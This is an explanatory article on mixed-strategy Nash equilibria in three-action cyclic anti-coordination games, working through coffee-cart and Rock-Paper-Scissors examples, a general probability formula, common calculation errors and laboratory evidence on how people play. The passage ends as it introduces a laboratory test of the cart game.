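# Mixed-strategy equilibrium in three-action anti-coordination games, and why people depart from it

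## What is a three-action anti-coordination game with cyclic payoffs?

In an anti-coordination game, two people choose at the same time, and each does better by choosing differently from the other. With three actions, the payoffs can form a cycle: B is the best reply to A, C is the best reply to B, and A is the best reply to C. Rock-Paper-Scissors has the same cycle of best replies. No pair of fixed choices in such a game is a best reply for both players, so game theory predicts that they will choose at random, with a specific probability for each action. Researchers often study these games to compare that prediction with what people do.

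Suppose Ines and Paul each run a coffee cart in a park with a one-way circular path. Every morning, each picks one of three pitches, A, B or C, without knowing the other's choice. Walkers pass the pitches in the order C, B, A and then C again. A crowd of the same size joins the path at each pitch, and each walker buys from the first cart they reach. If Ines sets up at B and Paul at A, she serves the crowds that join at B and C, while he serves only the crowd that joins at A. If we count the profit from one crowd as 1, she earns 2 and he earns 1. If they choose the same pitch, they undercut each other until neither makes any profit.

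| Own action | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

This is the even example. The table gives both players' earnings, each in the row for the player's own action and the column for the other player's. If Ines plays B and Paul plays A, she earns 2 (row B, column A) and he earns 1 (row A, column B).

The pitches are the game's actions and the numbers are its payoffs. One table serves both players because the game is symmetric, which means that a player's payoff does not depend on whether they are called player 1 or player 2 (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009, *Stable Games and their Dynamics*). The game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, but here the two carts together earn 3 when they stand apart and nothing when they stand together. Ines and Paul both benefit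 from keeping apart and compete only over who gets the larger share.

A best response is an action, or a mix of actions, with the highest expected payoff against what the other player does. If Paul is at A, Ines earns 0 at A, 2 at B and 1 at C (first column), so her best response is B. If he is at B, her best response is C, and if he is at C, it is A.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. No pair of fixed pitches meets this condition. Ines's pitch would have to be one step further round the cycle than Paul's, and his one step further round than hers. Two steps would then have to lead back to the starting point, but this cycle takes three. An agreement would not help either. If they agree that she takes B and he takes A, Paul can move to C and earn 2 instead of 1. Ines then does better at A, after which Paul does better at B, and so on without end.

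The only remaining option is to choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Paul goes to A half the time and to B and C a quarter of the time each. Ines then expects 0.75 from A (a quarter of 1 plus half of 0 plus a quarter of 2), 1.25 from B and 1 from C. Her best response is B, and any mix that includes A or C has a lower expected payoff.

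The even example's only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with probability one third on each pitch. *Circulant Games* (Granić and Kern, 2014) studies games in which each row of the payoff table is the previous row shifted by one place, as in the cart table. Its theorem on the number of equilibria gives exactly one for this case.

Osborne's (2004) textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* interprets such an equilibrium in two ways. In the first, each player randomises every time, like a coffee seller who rolls a die to choose where to park. In the second, nobody randomises. Each player in a large population always takes the same action, a fixed fraction of the population takes each action, and chance decides who meets whom. Either way, a player faces the same probabilities, and the pattern is a steady state in which nobody who knows it from experience wants to change.

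When choices are fixed, any payoff numbers that rank the outcomes correctly will do. When payoffs are averaged over chance outcomes, the numbers must also reflect how a player ranks gambles. Osborne makes the standard assumption that people prefer the gamble with the higher expected payoff, where payoffs need not equal money. For example, a person who dislikes risk may value the second unit of profit much less than the first. The cart table treats profit and payoff as the same thing, so it describes two sellers who care only about average profit.

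### Anti-coordination games that do have fixed equilibria

The cycle rules out equilibria in fixed choices, which anti-coordination alone would allow. In the best-known anti-coordination game, Chicken (also called Hawk-Dove), two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or go straight. Let a driver earn 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. The best response to going straight is to swerve, and vice versa, so both pairs of choices in which exactly one driver swerves are equilibria. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) defines two-action anti-coordination games generally as those in which each action is the better reply to the other, and finds that every such game has two equilibria in fixed choices and one in mixed strategies.

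Two-action games of this type are coordination games with the actions relabeled. If we swap the labels on one driver's actions, so that "swerve" for her has the same label as "straight" for him, the drivers want to match labels. The difficulty in Chicken is settling which of the two equilibria to play. A convention such as "the car from the right goes first" can solve it, because neither driver gains by breaking it alone. Relabeling can't turn the coffee-cart game into a coordination game, because no pair of pitches is one that both sellers would keep.

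Adding a third action does not by itself remove the fixed equilibria. If every mismatch in the cart game paid each player 1 and every match paid 0, any two different pitches would form an equilibrium. There would be six equilibria, because the players can occupy each of the three pairs of pitches in two ways. With Paul at A, Ines would have no reason to leave B for C, because she would earn 1 at either. The even example differs from this game only in that one of the two ways of avoiding Paul pays more than the other.

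A symmetric game, however, needs at least three actions to lack a fixed equilibrium. With two actions, either some action is a best response to itself, so both players can settle on it, or each action is the best response to the other, as in Chicken, so the players can settle on different actions. Matching Pennies, Osborne's opening example, has two actions and no fixed equilibrium, but it is not symmetric. Two people each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Only one player is trying to match the other, whereas in a three-action cycle each player tries both to catch the other and to avoid being caught.

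### Strict and loose senses of the term

Writers define "anti-coordination" differently. In the strict sense, copying the other player's action always gives a lower payoff than either alternative. The cart game qualifies because the lowest payoff in every column of its table is the 0 for standing at the same pitch. *Game Dynamics for Players with Social and Material Preferences* (2012) sets a stricter condition for three-action games with positive payoffs, requiring every mismatch to give a higher payoff than any match. The cart game also meets this condition after adding 1 to every payoff, which does not change how the actions compare. Chicken with the numbers above would fail it, because swerving alone gives a lower payoff than swerving together.

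Herold and Kuzmics (2020), in *The evolution of taking roles*, use "anti-coordination game" even more narrowly, only for Hawk-Dove games in which a player who yields prefers an opponent who does not. They call the other Hawk-Dove games conflict games, which by their definition include the Chicken game above.

Conditions that cover only fixed actions are also incomplete, because an opponent may mix. Suppose A earns 0, 3 and 3 against A, B and C, while B earns 1, 0 and 1, and C earns 3, 1 and 0. Matching is the worst reply to each fixed action, so the game looks strictly anti-coordinating. But if the opponent mixes equally between A and C, then A and C earn 1.5 each and B earns 1, so a player who avoids the opponent's actions chooses the worst reply. The game also lacks a cycle, because A and C are best responses to each other and an equal mix of the two earns more than B against every opponent.

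A definition for mixed strategies fills the gap by requiring that every worst response to any mix be among the actions the mix uses. It mirrors a condition on coordination games that Honda (2015) analyses in *Games with the Total Bandwagon Property*, under which every *best* response to a mix is among the actions in it. Fuhito Kojima and Satoru Takahashi study anti-coordination games in *Anti-Coordination Games and Dynamic Stability* (2007). The coffee-cart game meets the definition. If Paul uses only A and B, and goes to B with probability *q*, then Ines expects *q* from A and 1 + *q* from C. C always pays her more than A, so it is never her worst response, and by the symmetry of the table the same argument applies to the other two pairs.

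Rock-Paper-Scissors fails even the simple version. Against Rock, Paper wins, Rock ties and Scissors loses, so copying is the middling reply and the worst reply is a mismatch. The game has cyclic payoffs, and matching is never the best response, which makes it an anti-coordination game in a loose sense only. Hofbauer and Sandholm write its payoffs with a benefit *w* for a win, a cost *l* for a loss and 0 for a tie, where both *w* and *l* are positive:

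| Own action | Other chooses Rock | Other chooses Paper | Other chooses Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −*l* | *w* |
| Paper | *w* | 0 | −*l* |
| Scissors | −*l* | *w* | 0 |

Setting *w* = 2 and *l* = −1 in this table gives exactly the cart game. The two games belong to the same family and differ in the sign of *l*. When *l* is negative, even a "loss" has a higher payoff than a tie, so the players want to choose different actions; when *l* is positive, a tie is better than a loss. If *w* equals *l*, the game is zero-sum and the players have no common interest.

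Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, prove that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in fixed choices if and only if it is not a generalised Rock-Paper-Scissors game, a class based on cycles of best responses. Their theorem does not apply to the cart game, which is covered by the three-step argument above.

The distinction matters because most experiments use Rock-Paper-Scissors or variants of it. A player who matches the opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors loses nothing, while a coffee seller who matches a rival has made the worst choice available. Habits that people show in Rock-Paper-Scissors, particularly after a tie, may not carry over to the anti-coordination game.

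### What the cycle guarantees, and the uneven example

A cycle of best responses rules out pure-strategy equilibria, but it does not always ensure that players use all three actions. Suppose A earns 0, 2 and 4 against A, B and C, B earns 4, 0 and 0, and C earns 3, 4 and 3. The best responses still run from A to B to C to A. But if both players choose A a quarter of the time and C otherwise, A and C each earn 3 and B earns only 1, so neither player has a reason to play B and the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. B goes unused because C earns 3 against itself, nearly as much as the 4 that A earns against C.

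Herold and Kuzmics (2024), in *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference*, work out when this cannot happen. Excluding games with tied payoffs in a column, they list every symmetric three-action game whose only symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players use the same strategy) uses all three actions. Cyclic games qualify regardless of payoff sizes if matching is always the worst reply, as with the carts, or always the middle one, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. If matching is the worst reply to some actions and the middle one to others, as in the game just described, the payoffs must meet a further condition.

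The sizes still affect the probabilities. The uneven example is the cart game with a single change, which raises B's payoff against A from 2 to 4:

| Own action | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The three replies rank in the same order as before in every column. B was already the best response to A, so the cycle is intact, matching is still the worst reply, and the game stays in the family for which Herold and Kuzmics guarantee an equilibrium that uses all three actions. The best reply to any fixed choice is therefore the same in both games, but the best reply to a mixed strategy can differ. Against an opponent who picks each pitch a third of the time, every action in the even example earns 1. In the uneven example A and C still earn 1, but B earns 5/3, so a player who expects equal mixing should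 choose B every morning, and equal mixing is no longer an equilibrium.

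## How is the mixed equilibrium calculated?

Equal mixing is an equilibrium in the even example but not in the uneven one, so the equilibrium probabilities depend on the sizes of the payoffs. We can find them because, in equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff.

This follows because a mixed strategy's payoff is the weighted average of its actions' payoffs. Suppose Ines uses both A and B, and A earns her less than B against Paul's mix. She could raise her average by moving A's probability to B, so her mix is not a best response. An action she leaves unused may earn less than the ones she uses, but it can't earn more, or she would switch to it. Osborne also proves the converse, that if both conditions hold for both players, their strategies form an equilibrium.

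Ines's expected payoff at each pitch depends on Paul's probabilities, not her own. Paul's mix therefore makes her three pitches equally good, and her mix does the same for him. Osborne warns that equal payoffs are only a condition that any steady state has to meet, and that Paul does not choose his probabilities in order to keep Ines indifferent. Whether an indifferent player has a reason to use these exact probabilities is a separate question.

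The lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* apply the two conditions by choosing which actions each player uses, solving for the probabilities that give each player's chosen actions equal expected payoffs, and checking that no unused action has a higher expected payoff. When both players use all three actions, there are no unused actions to check, but every probability must still be positive.

### The two examples, line by line

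Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities with which Paul goes to A, B and C. Reading across the rows of the cart table, Ines expects:

- x₂ + 2x₃ from A
- 2x₁ + x₃ from B
- x₁ + 2x₂ from C

If A and B earn the same, then x₃ = 2x₁ − x₂. If B and C earn the same, then x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁. Setting the two expressions for x₃ equal gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 2x₂ − x₁, so x₁ = x₂, and either equation then gives x₃ = x₁. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each is 1/3.

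We can check this by putting 1/3 back into the three lines. Each pitch earns 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so Ines can't gain by changing her mix. The table is the same for Paul, so he can't gain either if Ines uses the same mix. A rougher check is to average the sellers' combined earnings. They pick the same pitch a third of the time and earn nothing, and otherwise they share 3, so on average they make 2 between them, or 1 each.

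In the uneven example only the line for B changes:

- x₂ + 2x₃ from A
- 4x₁ + x₃ from B
- x₁ + 2x₂ from C

A and B have the same expected payoff if x₃ = 4x₁ − x₂, and B and C do if x₃ = 2x₂ − 3x₁. Equating the two expressions for x₃ gives 7x₁ = 3x₂, so x₂ = (7/3)x₁ and x₃ = 4x₁ − (7/3)x₁ = (5/3)x₁. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 3 : 7 : 5, and since they sum to 1, x₁ = 1/5, x₂ = 7/15 and x₃ = 1/3.

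Substituting them back:

- A earns 7/15 + 10/15 = 17/15
- B earns 12/15 + 5/15 = 17/15
- C earns 3/15 + 14/15 = 17/15

B's payoff against A has doubled from 2 to 4, yet the equilibrium payoff has risen only from 1 to about 1.13. A seller at B gets the higher payoff only when the other is at A, and both sellers now go to A less often. Both would do better if they still chose each location a third of the time, averaging 11/9, or about 1.22. But a seller at B would average 5/3 against that mix, so each would want to move to B.

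### A formula for any cyclic game

Solving the equations afresh for every table is unnecessary, because a single formula covers all of them. It is simplest to begin by removing the payoffs for matching. If every payoff in one column changes by the same amount, all of Ines's actions gain or lose equally when Paul makes that choice, so the comparison between them stays the same. We can therefore subtract the matching payoff from each column, which leaves zeros on the diagonal:

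| Own action | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −b₂ | a₃ |
| B | a₁ | 0 | −b₃ |
| C | −b₁ | a₂ | 0 |

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the payoffs from the best replies to A, B and C, and −b₁, −b₂ and −b₃ are the payoffs from the remaining replies, all measured relative to matching. Like *l* in the previous section, the b's are positive in Rock-Paper-Scissors and negative in a strict anti-coordination game. In the even example, every a is 2 and every b is −1. The uneven example differs only in that a₁ is 4.

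Making A and B pay the same, and then B and C, gives two equations:

- a₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = (a₃ + b₃)x₃
- (a₁ + b₁)x₁ = a₂x₂ + b₃x₃

To get rid of x₂, multiply the upper equation by a₂ and the lower one by b₂, and add them. The term a₂b₂x₂ then appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

(a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + b₁b₂)x₁ = (a₂a₃ + a₂b₃ + b₂b₃)x₃.

This fixes the ratio of A's probability to C's. Moving every label one step round the cycle gives the ratio of B's probability to A's in the same way. The three probabilities are therefore proportional to these weights:

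- A: a₂a₃ + a₂b₃ + b₂b₃
- B: a₁a₃ + a₃b₁ + b₁b₃
- C: a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + b₁b₂

Each action's equilibrium probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. In the uneven example, the weights are again 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 for A, 8 − 2 + 1 = 7 for B and 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 for C. When matching pays nothing, the equilibrium payoff is a₁a₂a₃ − b₁b₂b₃ divided by the sum of the weights, or (16 + 1)/15 in this example. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) gives the same formula in different notation for any three-action game with zeros on the diagonal, cyclic or not.

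In matrix notation the condition is **Ax** = *v* **1**, where the bold **A** is the payoff table (not the action A), **x** is the column of probabilities, **1** is a column of ones and *v* is the common payoff. For a quick solution by hand, one can set *v* to 1, solve the three equations, and rescale the results to add up to 1. For the uneven table, the equations x₂ + 2x₃ = 1, 4x₁ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 give x₁ = 3/17, x₂ = 7/17 and x₃ = 5/17. These add up to 15/17, so dividing each by 15/17 gives the probabilities, and *v* is 17/15.

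The quick method fails if the true *v* is 0, as in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, because no rescaling turns 0 into 1. Adding a constant to every payoff solves the problem. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) scores a win as 2, a tie as 1 and a loss as 0, so solving the equations gives 1/3 for each action directly.

The same approach works with more actions. In *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) use a square table whose rows are the payoff differences between neighbouring actions, with a final row of ones. Each action's weight is a cofactor of that table, the signed determinant of what remains after deleting the final row and that action's column. They prove that exactly one mix gives all the actions the same payoff and each a positive probability if and only if all the cofactors have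 the same sign. With three actions, the cofactors are the weights listed above.

### Testing the formula on an experimental game

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, designed payoff tables whose equilibrium is deliberately not a third each. One of them has these payoffs for the row player:

| Own action | Other chooses Rock | Other chooses Paper | Other chooses Scissors |
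|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Paper | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| Scissors | 0 | 72 | 60 |

Matching always pays 60. After subtracting it, the a's are 12, 12 and 6, and the b's are 60, 60 and 30. The weights are:

- Rock: 72 + 360 + 1,800 = 2,232
- Paper: 72 + 360 + 1,800 = 2,232
- Scissors: 144 + 720 + 3,600 = 4,464

The equilibrium mix is therefore (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which agrees with the article. Each action earns 48 on average against this mix. For example, Rock earns a quarter of 60, a quarter of 0 and half of 66.

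The columns give the same answer with almost no arithmetic. After the subtraction, the best reply earns 12 against Rock and against Paper, and the remaining reply earns −60. Against Scissors, both numbers are half as large, 6 and −30. If the Scissors column were the same size as the others, each action would be played a third of the time. Halving a column halves its effect on every average, so Scissors must be played twice as often as each of the others to keep the averages equal, a ratio of 1 : 1 : 2. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* notes that the same kind of rescaling can turn any equilibrium that uses all the actions into equal mixing.

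A second table in the experiment has a's of 60, 60 and 30 and b's of 12, 12 and 6. The large and small numbers have changed places, but the weights, the equilibrium mix and the payoff of 48 stay the same. Cason and colleagues wanted two games with identical equilibria for which theories of learning predict different behaviour.

### Why there is no other equilibrium

The formula finds the only equilibrium in which both players use all three actions. There might be other equilibria in which at least one player uses only one or two actions, and the two players need not use the same ones. Each player's three actions form seven possible sets (three single actions, three pairs and the full set), so, as Osborne points out, a game of this size has 49 combinations to check. In a cyclic anti-coordination game, a single argument rules out 48 of them.

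As the previous section showed, if Paul never goes to C, then C always pays Ines more than A. She therefore never goes to A. The same comparison works for the other two pitches:

| If one player never uses | this reply | always beats this one | so the other player never uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | B |
| B | B | C | C |
| C | C | A | A |

According to the rows, if Paul never uses A, Ines never uses B. Then Paul never uses C, so Ines never uses A, and so Paul never uses B. That leaves Paul with no pitch, which is impossible. Starting with any other missing pitch, or with Ines, leads to the same contradiction.

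Both players must therefore use all three pitches. Each player's mix then has to satisfy the equal-payoff equations. Their only solution is the mix already found, so there is no other equilibrium, symmetric or asymmetric.

The argument depends only on the order of the three replies in each column, not on the size of the gaps between them. It therefore covers the uneven example, and it would still hold if Ines and Paul had different payoffs in the same order. It also works for Rock-Paper-Scissors, although the better reply is different. Against someone who never plays Rock, Scissors always does better than Paper, because Scissors beats Paper and ties with Scissors, while Paper ties with Paper and loses to Scissors. So the other player never uses Paper, and the rest of the argument is the same.

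Herold and Kuzmics use the first step of this reasoning for anti-coordination games, where the missing action always beats one of the other two. The first step is enough for their result because it concerns symmetric equilibria, in which both players leave out the same action. Granić and Kern's theorem covers asymmetric equilibria too, but it applies to the even example and not to the uneven one, whose rows are not shifted copies of each other.

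For win-or-lose games with equal stakes, Thananopavarn gives a different proof of uniqueness that works for any number of actions. If a tie scores 1, a win 2 and a loss 0, the payoff table has ones on the diagonal and even numbers everywhere else, so its determinant is odd. The determinant therefore can't be zero, which means the equations for a mix of all the actions have at most one solution. Thananopavarn then applies the same reasoning to equilibria that leave some actions out. The proof depends on these scores, so it does not extend to games with unequal stakes.

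### The effect of changing one payoff

Letting B's payoff against A be any number *t* of at least 2, instead of just 2 or 4, shows the pattern more clearly. The weights become 3 for A, 2*t* − 1 for B and *t* + 1 for C:

| B's payoff against A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 7/15 | 1/3 | 17/15 |
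| 9 | 1/10 | 17/30 | 1/3 | 37/30 |

Raising the prize for catching someone at A doesn't change C's probability. The expected payoffs from A and C have the same formulas as before and must still be equal, so x₂ + 2x₃ = x₁ + 2x₂. This simplifies to 2x₃ = x₁ + x₂, and since the three probabilities sum to 1, x₃ must be 1/3. The probabilities of A and B therefore always sum to 2/3. As the prize grows, people must go to A less often, and to B more often by the same amount, or B would have a higher expected payoff than the other pitches.

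B becomes more common because each seller's mix has to make the other's pitches equally good, not because sellers choose B more often when they earn more there. A variant in which only one seller's payoff changes shows this. Suppose Ines earns 4 at B when Paul is at A, perhaps because she has a loyal customer there, while Paul's payoffs stay as they were in the even example. In equilibrium, Paul's mix moves to (1/5, 7/15, 1/3), which makes Ines's pitches equally good. Paul's payoffs have not changed, so Ines's mix stays at a third each. Paul therefore visits B more often, while Ines visits it as often as before. Her expected payoff rises to 17/15 and his remains 1.

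In every cyclic game where the formula gives positive weights, raising a₁, both players' payoff from the best reply to A, makes A less common. A's weight does not depend on a₁, but each unit added to a₁ raises B's weight by a₃ and C's by a₂ + b₂. Both amounts are positive because a best reply beats both alternatives. The other payoffs determine how the probability that A loses is split between B and C. It all goes to B in the cart game, and to C in Rock-Paper-Scissors with wins of 1 and losses of 1.

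Suppose that in Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who beats Scissors with Rock earns 2 instead of 1, but the player with Scissors still loses only 1. The equilibrium mix becomes 1/3 Rock, 5/12 Paper and 1/4 Scissors. Rock now earns more against Scissors, so players must choose Scissors less often to keep their opponents from favoring Rock. Rock's share stays at 1/3, and Paper's share rises by as much as Scissors' share falls.

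Changing the payoff for all wins equally has no such effect. *Optimal cooperation-trap strategies for the iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) studies a version in which a loss pays 0, a tie pays 1 and every win pays *a*, where *a* > 1. The equilibrium probabilities stay at one third each for any such *a*, and only the expected payoff, (1 + *a*)/3, changes.

### A shortcut for zero-sum games

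In a zero-sum game, each pair of actions has a single stake, the amount that the loser pays the winner. In equilibrium, each action's probability is proportional to the stake between the other two. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, the probability of Rock is proportional to the stake between Paper and Scissors. The web page *Ternary Plots* gives the same rule.

The rule follows from the general formula. In a zero-sum game the winner's gain from each pair equals the loser's loss, so b₁ = a₃, b₂ = a₁ and b₃ = a₂. A's weight becomes a₂a₃ + a₂a₂ + a₁a₂, which is a₂ times the sum of all three stakes. The other two weights have the same sum as a factor, so it cancels, leaving a₂ for A, a₃ for B and a₁ for C. A's weight, a₂, is what C wins from B, which is the stake between the two actions other than A.

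If the stake between Rock and Scissors doubles from 1 to 2 and the others stay at 1, the weights are 1 for Rock, 2 for Paper and 1 for Scissors, so the equilibrium mix is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). In equilibrium, players use Rock less often than before and Paper more, even though Rock's best possible win has doubled.

Doubling the stake changes two payoffs. The first is Rock's larger win against Scissors, which, as in the previous example, lowers Scissors from 1/3 to 1/4 and raises Paper to 5/12. The second is Scissors' larger loss to Rock. If Rock stayed at 1/3, Scissors would be a worse choice than the other two and no one would play it, so Rock must fall to 1/4. Paper takes up the share that both have lost, which brings it to 1/2.

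With the doubled stake, Rock averages +1/3 against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, while Paper averages 0 and Scissors −1/3. Everyone would then want to play Rock, but Paper beats Rock. In equilibrium, players must therefore choose Paper often enough to offset the bonus on Rock.

Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, used this game in an experiment because it separates equilibrium play from equal mixing. They added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. A tie pays 2 points to each player, Rock against Scissors pays 4 and 0, and the other wins pay 3 and 1. Against the mix (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the three actions earn:

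- Rock: 2/4 + 1/2 + 4/4 = 2
- Paper: 3/4 + 2/2 + 1/4 = 2
- Scissors: 0/4 + 3/2 + 2/4 = 2

The shortcut is reliable only when the winner gains as much as the loser loses. In the one-sided version, where Rock wins 2 from Scissors but Scissors loses only 1, applying the shortcut to the wins gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), but the correct mix is (1/3, 5/12, 1/4).

### Common errors

If opponents play each action a third of the time, an action earns a third of its row's total. Equal mixing is therefore the equilibrium exactly when the three rows of the table have the same total, which a cycle among the actions doesn't guarantee. In the even example, every row adds up to 3. The totals are 3, 5 and 3 in the uneven example and 126, 162 and 132 in the table from Cason and colleagues, so equal mixing isn't the equilibrium in either.

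Another mistake is to give the extra probability to the action whose payoff has gone up. Even people who have done the calculation can easily make it. Zhang and colleagues give the equilibrium correctly in their methods section, but in their results section they describe it as 50% Rock, 25% Paper and 25% Scissors. Against that mix, Rock and Paper both earn 2.25 points and Scissors only 1.25. Nobody would then play Scissors, so the mix can't be an equilibrium.

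A subtler error is to equalise the wrong player's payoffs. Ines might look for the probabilities that give her the same average wherever Paul goes, which means working down the columns of her table instead of across the rows. In the uneven example, that produces 7/15 for A, 1/5 for B and 1/3 for C, with the probabilities of A and B the wrong way round. This mix guarantees Ines an average of 17/15 whatever Paul does. But if both sellers used it, each would average 33/15 at B and only 13/15 at A or C, so both would want to switch to B. In a symmetric zero-sum game, working down the columns gives the same answer as working across the rows, so practice with Rock-Paper-Scissors does not reveal the mistake.

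The last error is to accept a solution without checking for negative numbers. In the cyclic game from the previous section in which players leave B unused, the a's are 4, 4 and 1 and the b's are −3, −2 and 3. The weights are therefore 10, −8 and 14, which would make the probabilities 5/8, −1/2 and 7/8. These numbers add up to 1 and give every action the same payoff, but they are not a valid mixed strategy because B's probability cannot be negative.

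Setting the negative number to zero and rescaling the others also gives the wrong answer. The result is 5/12 for A and 7/12 for C, but in equilibrium players choose A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4. As Thananopavarn also notes, a solution with entries that are not positive may not be the equilibrium, so the calculation has to start again with fewer actions.

The weights are always positive in strict anti-coordination games and games of the Rock-Paper-Scissors type. Every game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium, and the chain argument shows that in these two types it must use all three actions. One of the weights can be negative only when the b's have different signs, and the further condition that Herold and Kuzmics place on such games rules this out. In the example just given, the condition requires C to earn less than 1 against itself, but C earns 3.

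## Do people choose the three actions in equilibrium proportions?

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors and in the even cart game, people can choose in equilibrium proportions without knowing anything about equilibrium. Suppose a park warden finds that Ines set up about 100 times at each pitch over 300 mornings. Those counts are consistent with three explanations. She may be mixing as the theory predicts. She may not care where she goes, because every pitch earns the same against a rival who spreads himself evenly. Or she may rotate strictly through A, B and C, in which case Paul could predict her every move.

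Group totals are even less informative, because they can be equal even if each seller has a fixed pitch and nobody randomises. If the same two sellers met every day, they could learn each other's habits, and fixed pitches would not be an equilibrium.

Games with an unequal equilibrium mix are more informative. In the uneven example, a seller in equilibrium goes to B on 47% of mornings, and a careless one on about 33%. Over 100 mornings, chance typically shifts such a share by about five percentage points, so the warden could usually tell the two apart. But B also offers the largest prize, so a seller who just chases the prize will favour it too. The Rock-Paper-Scissors game in which Rock wins a double stake from Scissors separates prize-chasing from equilibrium play. Players who chase the prize choose Rock too often, careless players choose each action about equally, and players in equilibrium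 choose Paper half the time.

### An experiment with unequal proportions

Zhang and colleagues ran this game with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played 100 rounds against the same anonymous partner. After each round, players saw their points for that round and their running total. They earned one cent for every two points plus a fixed 50 cents, and the average player made about $1.50 in 14 minutes. The analysis covers 45 pairs.

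Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez, in *Paper-Rock-Scissors*, an earlier account of the same experiment, give the exact shares:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Players' choices in round 1 | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Players' choices in all 100 rounds | 31.8% | 34.8% | 33.3% |

Over the whole game, players chose each action close to a third of the time. A test found no clear difference between the three shares (p = 0.16, meaning that gaps at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the true shares were equal). This doesn't prove that the shares are equal, but Paper's share was 15 percentage points below its equilibrium value. Players did not move towards the equilibrium mix over the rounds.

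Individuals varied much more than the average suggests. For each player, Zhang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the player's three shares and a target mix. The average distance was 0.21 from the equilibrium mix and 0.14 from equal mixing. They conclude that people played neither mix, because both averages are reliably above zero. That test is too strict, because a distance can't be negative, so chance alone pushes the average above zero even when players follow the mix. Someone who chose each action with probability one third would be about 0.07 from equal mixing, on average, after 100 rounds. The observed 0.14 is twice that, so many players had favourite actions, but different players favoured different ones.

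According to the earlier account, the researchers dropped pairs in which someone chose the same action more than half the time. That rule would often exclude equilibrium players, who choose Paper half the time on average and will often go slightly over. According to the journal article, the rule applied to consecutive repetitions, and a player in equilibrium would rarely break that version. Either way, the rule removed only three of 48 pairs, too few to hide much equilibrium play.

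A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not show players the payoff table. Nobody could have calculated the equilibrium before starting, so the early rounds are not evidence against it. Players who assumed the familiar rules, with every win worth the same, would have been playing the equilibrium of that game if they chose each action a third of the time.

Still, players had time to discover the payoffs. If all nine outcomes are equally likely, a player has a 97% chance of meeting any particular one within 30 rounds, which leaves 70 rounds to respond to the unusual payoffs. But players had little incentive to respond. Against opponents with the observed shares, Rock earned an average of 2.32 points, Paper 1.98 and Scissors 1.71. A player who always chose Rock, against a partner who never reacted, would have gained about 32 points over the session, or 16 cents. The experiment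 is therefore good evidence that people do not find the equilibrium mix in a quarter of an hour of low-stakes play, but weak evidence about people who know the payoffs and have more to gain.

Although the shares were nearly equal, many players did not choose at random. For each player, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the next move depended on having just won, tied or lost. It did for 36 of the 90, whereas a test at the usual 5% level would flag only four or five by chance. Some of the 36 tended to repeat an action after winning and change it after losing, and others did the opposite. These habits cancelled out across the group, so on average players repeated their last action about a third of the time after a win, a tie or a loss.

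In another experiment, 196 people each played against one of two computer programs. They knew that the opponent was a program but not how it chose. After a win or a loss, each program followed its rule with probability 0.8, and after a tie it chose at random. The first program's rule was to repeat its action after a win and, after a loss, to switch to the action that beats the one it had just played. If it lost with Rock, for example, the rule was to play Paper next. The second program's rule was to repeat its action after a loss and, after a win, to switch to the action it had just beaten.

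Against such an opponent, a player who spots the pattern can do much better than by playing the equilibrium mix. The best reply every time would earn about 60 more wins than losses per 100 rounds. The participants finished 5 wins ahead of the program that repeated after winning and 19 ahead of the one that repeated after losing. They could apparently tell when an opponent was about to repeat its action, but had trouble predicting which action it would switch to. People who miss a pattern this strong are unlikely to notice that an opponent chooses Paper 35% of the time instead of 50%, so a partner's small departures from equilibrium would probably do little to change their own mix.

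### The cart game in the laboratory

These results may not carry over to games in which matching is the worst outcome. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) tested such a game, based on one that Moulin and Vial proposed in 1978. The tested game is the even example with every payoff multiplied by 100.

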